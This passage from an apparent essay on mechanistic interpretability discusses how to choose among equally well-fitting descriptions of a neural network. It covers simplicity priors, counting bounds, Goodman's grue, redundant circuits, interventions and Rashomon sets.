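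Testing changes the odds much more. After 4,096 inputs have been tested without an exception, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the rule. If there is still no exception when only 82 inputs are left to test, the odds are about 100 to 1.

### Fitting by luck

A better argument for simplicity relies on counting. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of at most L bits, so few short descriptions are available to fit the data by luck. Suppose a description is wrong on at least 5% of inputs. The probability that it makes no errors on 500 randomly chosen inputs is at most 0.95^500, or about 7 in a trillion. The probability that any such description of at most L bits passes is therefore below

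2^(L+1) × 0.95^500

| Maximum length | Inputs tested | Chance that a bad description passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 500 | below 1 in 65,000 |
| 33 bits | 500 | below 1 in 8 |
| 33 bits | 676 | below 1 in 65,000 |
| 40 bits | 500 | no useful limit |

This argument doesn't assume that networks are simple, and it holds under any code that the investigator fixes before seeing the results. A perfect fit by a 20-bit description is stronger evidence than a perfect fit by a 33-bit one.

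But the table also shows that the advantage is small for someone who has the network, because running 176 more inputs makes up for 13 bits of extra length. The bound also covers only what the investigator sampled. If the 500 tests are ordinary inputs, it limits errors about the network's outputs but not about its internal steps. To extend the bound to those steps, the investigator would also have to sample swaps of internal states.

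### What training favours

A third argument is that training tends to produce simple functions, so a simple description is more likely to be true. A single unit shows why this might happen. Let the unit output 1 if

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + c > 0

where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and w1, w2 and c can each be −1, 0 or 1. The 27 possible settings produce 13 different functions. Twelve settings give "always 0", four give "always 1", and each of the other 11 functions has just one setting. Someone who chose a setting at random would get one of the two constant functions 59% of the time.

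Training doesn't choose weights at random, so this is only suggestive. But if training large networks has a similar bias, that is a reason to expect their behaviour to have a simple description, at least where tests so far haven't settled the question.

The same count gives much less support to simple accounts of mechanism. "Always 0" is common because many settings produce it. In one, all three numbers are 0, while in another, w1 is 1 and c is −1, so the unit reads x1 but can never exceed the threshold. Someone who knows only that a randomly set unit always outputs 0 should give the all-zero setting a probability of 1 in 12.

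The networks trained on group multiplication more often learned the representations that needed fewer hidden units, which is some evidence that training can favour economical mechanisms too. But this tendency was found in one family of small networks, and it can't show that a particular network has the simplest mechanism for its task.

### Easier to use

Short descriptions are also easier to remember, check and apply. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate a model only if it has no more than a handful of interacting parts. Ease of use is a good reason to adopt a short description, but it isn't evidence that the description is true.

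Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that simplicity is a reason to work with a scientific theory, not a reason to believe it. In his view, accepting a theory requires believing only that it is right about what people can observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, treat simplicity and their other explanatory virtues as reliable indicators of truth. The counting argument supports them on sampled behaviour but not on mechanisms that nobody has tested by intervention.

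### Simple in which language?

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" only to people whose language starts with "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

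An invented word can undermine a comparison of the lengths of two descriptions of a network. Suppose a number is "neven" if it is even and below 10,000, or odd and at least 10,000. If an investigator has tested a network only on numbers below 10,000, "it detects even numbers" and "it detects neven numbers" fit the results equally well. Which description is shorter depends on which of the two words the language already has.

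Less contrived languages also give different results. In logic gates, the OR-first description of the door is shorter, with two gates instead of three. If the only building block is a ReLU unit, each algorithm needs two units, so the OR-first description is no longer shorter. Its algorithm can compute ReLU(code + fingerprint) and then ReLU(2·badge + the first result − 2).

Fixing the language in advance stops investigators from inventing one to suit a favourite description, but it doesn't show that they chose the right one. They can at least rank the candidates in several reasonable languages and give no weight to an advantage that appears in only one. They can also test the disputed cases right away, which nobody could do with Goodman's emeralds. Running the network on 10,000 and 10,001 settles the question about "neven".

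### One extra node

Méloux and colleagues ask whether researchers should reject an explanation just because it has one more node than an entirely different one. In their experiments, preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one.

A prior based on code length gives only a weak reason to prefer a smaller circuit. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so a small circuit is 144 times as probable as any particular circuit that adds one head to it. But as with the exceptions to the short rule, there are over a hundred ways to add a head, so together the larger circuits are about as probable as the small one.

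A node count also doesn't measure what the extra node does. The investigator can ablate that node, or replace its value with the one it takes on another input, and see whether the larger circuit predicts the result better than the smaller one.

### Networks with more than one mechanism

The most serious objection to choosing the simplest mechanism is that the network may contain several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a small example. Two parts, P and Q, each copy an input X, which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either P or Q is 1, so it always equals X.

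If an investigator sets everything outside a circuit to zero, the circuits containing only P, only Q, or both all reproduce every output. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both parts, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between P and Q. No preference that treats P and Q alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

Two interventions are enough to identify the right circuit. When X is 0 and the investigator sets P to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only Q predicts 0, so this result rules it out. Setting Q to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only P in the same way. Omitting Q would matter to anyone who wanted to remove the behaviour, because deleting P alone would have no effect.

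*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of ties. In underspecification, the class of candidate descriptions is flexible enough to fit the limited evidence in many ways, and restricting the class helps. In overdetermination, several parts of the network are each enough to produce the behaviour, and the remedy is more interventions. Preferring simpler descriptions can help with underspecification, but with overdetermination it can leave out parts of the network that can produce the behaviour. In large networks, parts may substitute for each other only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal this.

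Ties of this kind also occur in trained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that appeared to cause a model's answers to ordinary questions and tested every subset of each group. In models from three families, alternative sufficient subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. An investigator who has found one sufficient group should therefore search hardest for others on questions where the model's confidence is low.

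### Choosing by purpose

Some researchers don't expect a single best description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what they want to use the explanation for. Crude interventions, performance guarantees and scientific curiosity call for different amounts of detail. Gauderis and colleagues also accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and computing ability.

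Some choices between tied descriptions are still better than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks investigators to state which questions the description should answer, which forms it may take and how they will measure errors. Once they have done so, how well each candidate answers the questions is a matter of fact. The paper concedes that someone could still pick questions that favour a preferred candidate, but readers would see which questions they picked.

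If the user wants to predict the network's outputs, two descriptions are interchangeable when they give the same outputs on every input the user expects. Editing the network requires a description that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a part, so one that leaves out a backup pathway fails.

An audit also requires that a second competent analyst would reach the same conclusion. Mahale's rule is that, with a tolerance of α, a statement about a network is fit to file only if it follows from at least a share 1 − α of the defensible analyses. The loosest tolerance in his plan required a share of 80%, but the most common statement about GPT-2 Small followed from only 41.1%. The vaguest statement for a person affected by a decision had only two possible versions, and it still reached only 73%. An auditor could reject all of these statements even if one of them were true.

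An explanation's usefulness can also make its errors harder to notice. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute about methods that swap values along chosen directions. Critics objected that such swaps can activate normally dormant pathways, so the explanation misrepresents the network. Defenders of one method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once both sides state their goals, but this resolves it only for people who want control. Someone who wants to know what the network does without intervention still has reason to reject the explanation.

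### Several levels at once

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists and neuroscientists routinely describe mechanisms at several levels, and according to the paper there is no reason to treat the lowest level as the most real. It suggests explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models suited to different aims.

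Pluralism works well for descriptions that can be true together. "The hidden layer of network A counts the 1s" and "both hidden units of network A read the plain sum of the inputs" describe the network at different levels, and the second helps explain the first. Pluralism can't reconcile the OR-first and AND-first descriptions as accounts of the steps in network D, because they make opposite predictions about the same swap.

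A harder case would be two incompatible descriptions that agree on every input and every intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. But physicists can usually translate one formulation into the other, so they may be closer to rewordings than to conflicting descriptions. If no possible test could single out one algorithm, even someone who believes that a network implements a particular one would have no grounds for saying which.

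### Reporting the whole set

Researchers who build predictive models face a similar problem, because many models can fit the same data almost equally well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) explains that the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If the best loss is 0.20 and the tolerance is 5% of that loss, the set includes every model with a loss of at most 0.21.

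*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that sets of models with nearly equal accuracy are large in practice, and that an input's importance can vary substantially between models in the same set. The same input can even raise the prediction in one model and lower it in another. The paper's remedy is to restrict the set during training. That may help people still building a network, but it can't settle a tie between descriptions of a network that already exists.

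An investigator can apply the same idea to descriptions of a single network by keeping every candidate whose score is within a stated tolerance of the best, then reporting what they have in common and where they differ. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of models that predict actions in driving scenes, proposes a "consensus explanation" built from the features that are most consistently important across the models. It also suggests using the variation between explanations as a measure of uncertainty.

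The overlap between candidates varies greatly from case to case. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which worked well for its copying task. In Mahale's study, a typical pair of circuits shared so few edges that this method would have left out nearly every edge.

A list of shared parts can also mislead when parts substitute for one another. Suppose four circuits fit equally well: P, R and S; Q, R and S; P, R and T; and Q, R and T. They share only R, which may do nothing on its own. The description "R, with either P or Q and either S or T" covers all four. For the network with two copies of X, the shared list would be empty, and the accurate report is that either copy is enough.

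*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes the Rashomon ratio, the share of all possible models that belong to the set. A small ratio doesn't imply a unique answer. In Méloux and colleagues' main example, only about 0.03% of the 262,144 sets of connections are perfect circuits, but that is still 85 circuits. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* also defines a set of acceptable explanations by their distance from a known correct one, but an investigator studying a trained network rarely knows the correct explanation.

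If the complete set of tied descriptions is too large to find, an investigator can still word the result accurately. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding that a circuit is unique because it exists. Finding one circuit with the right outputs supports calling it "a circuit" for the behaviour, but the investigator also needs evidence against the alternatives to call it "the circuit".
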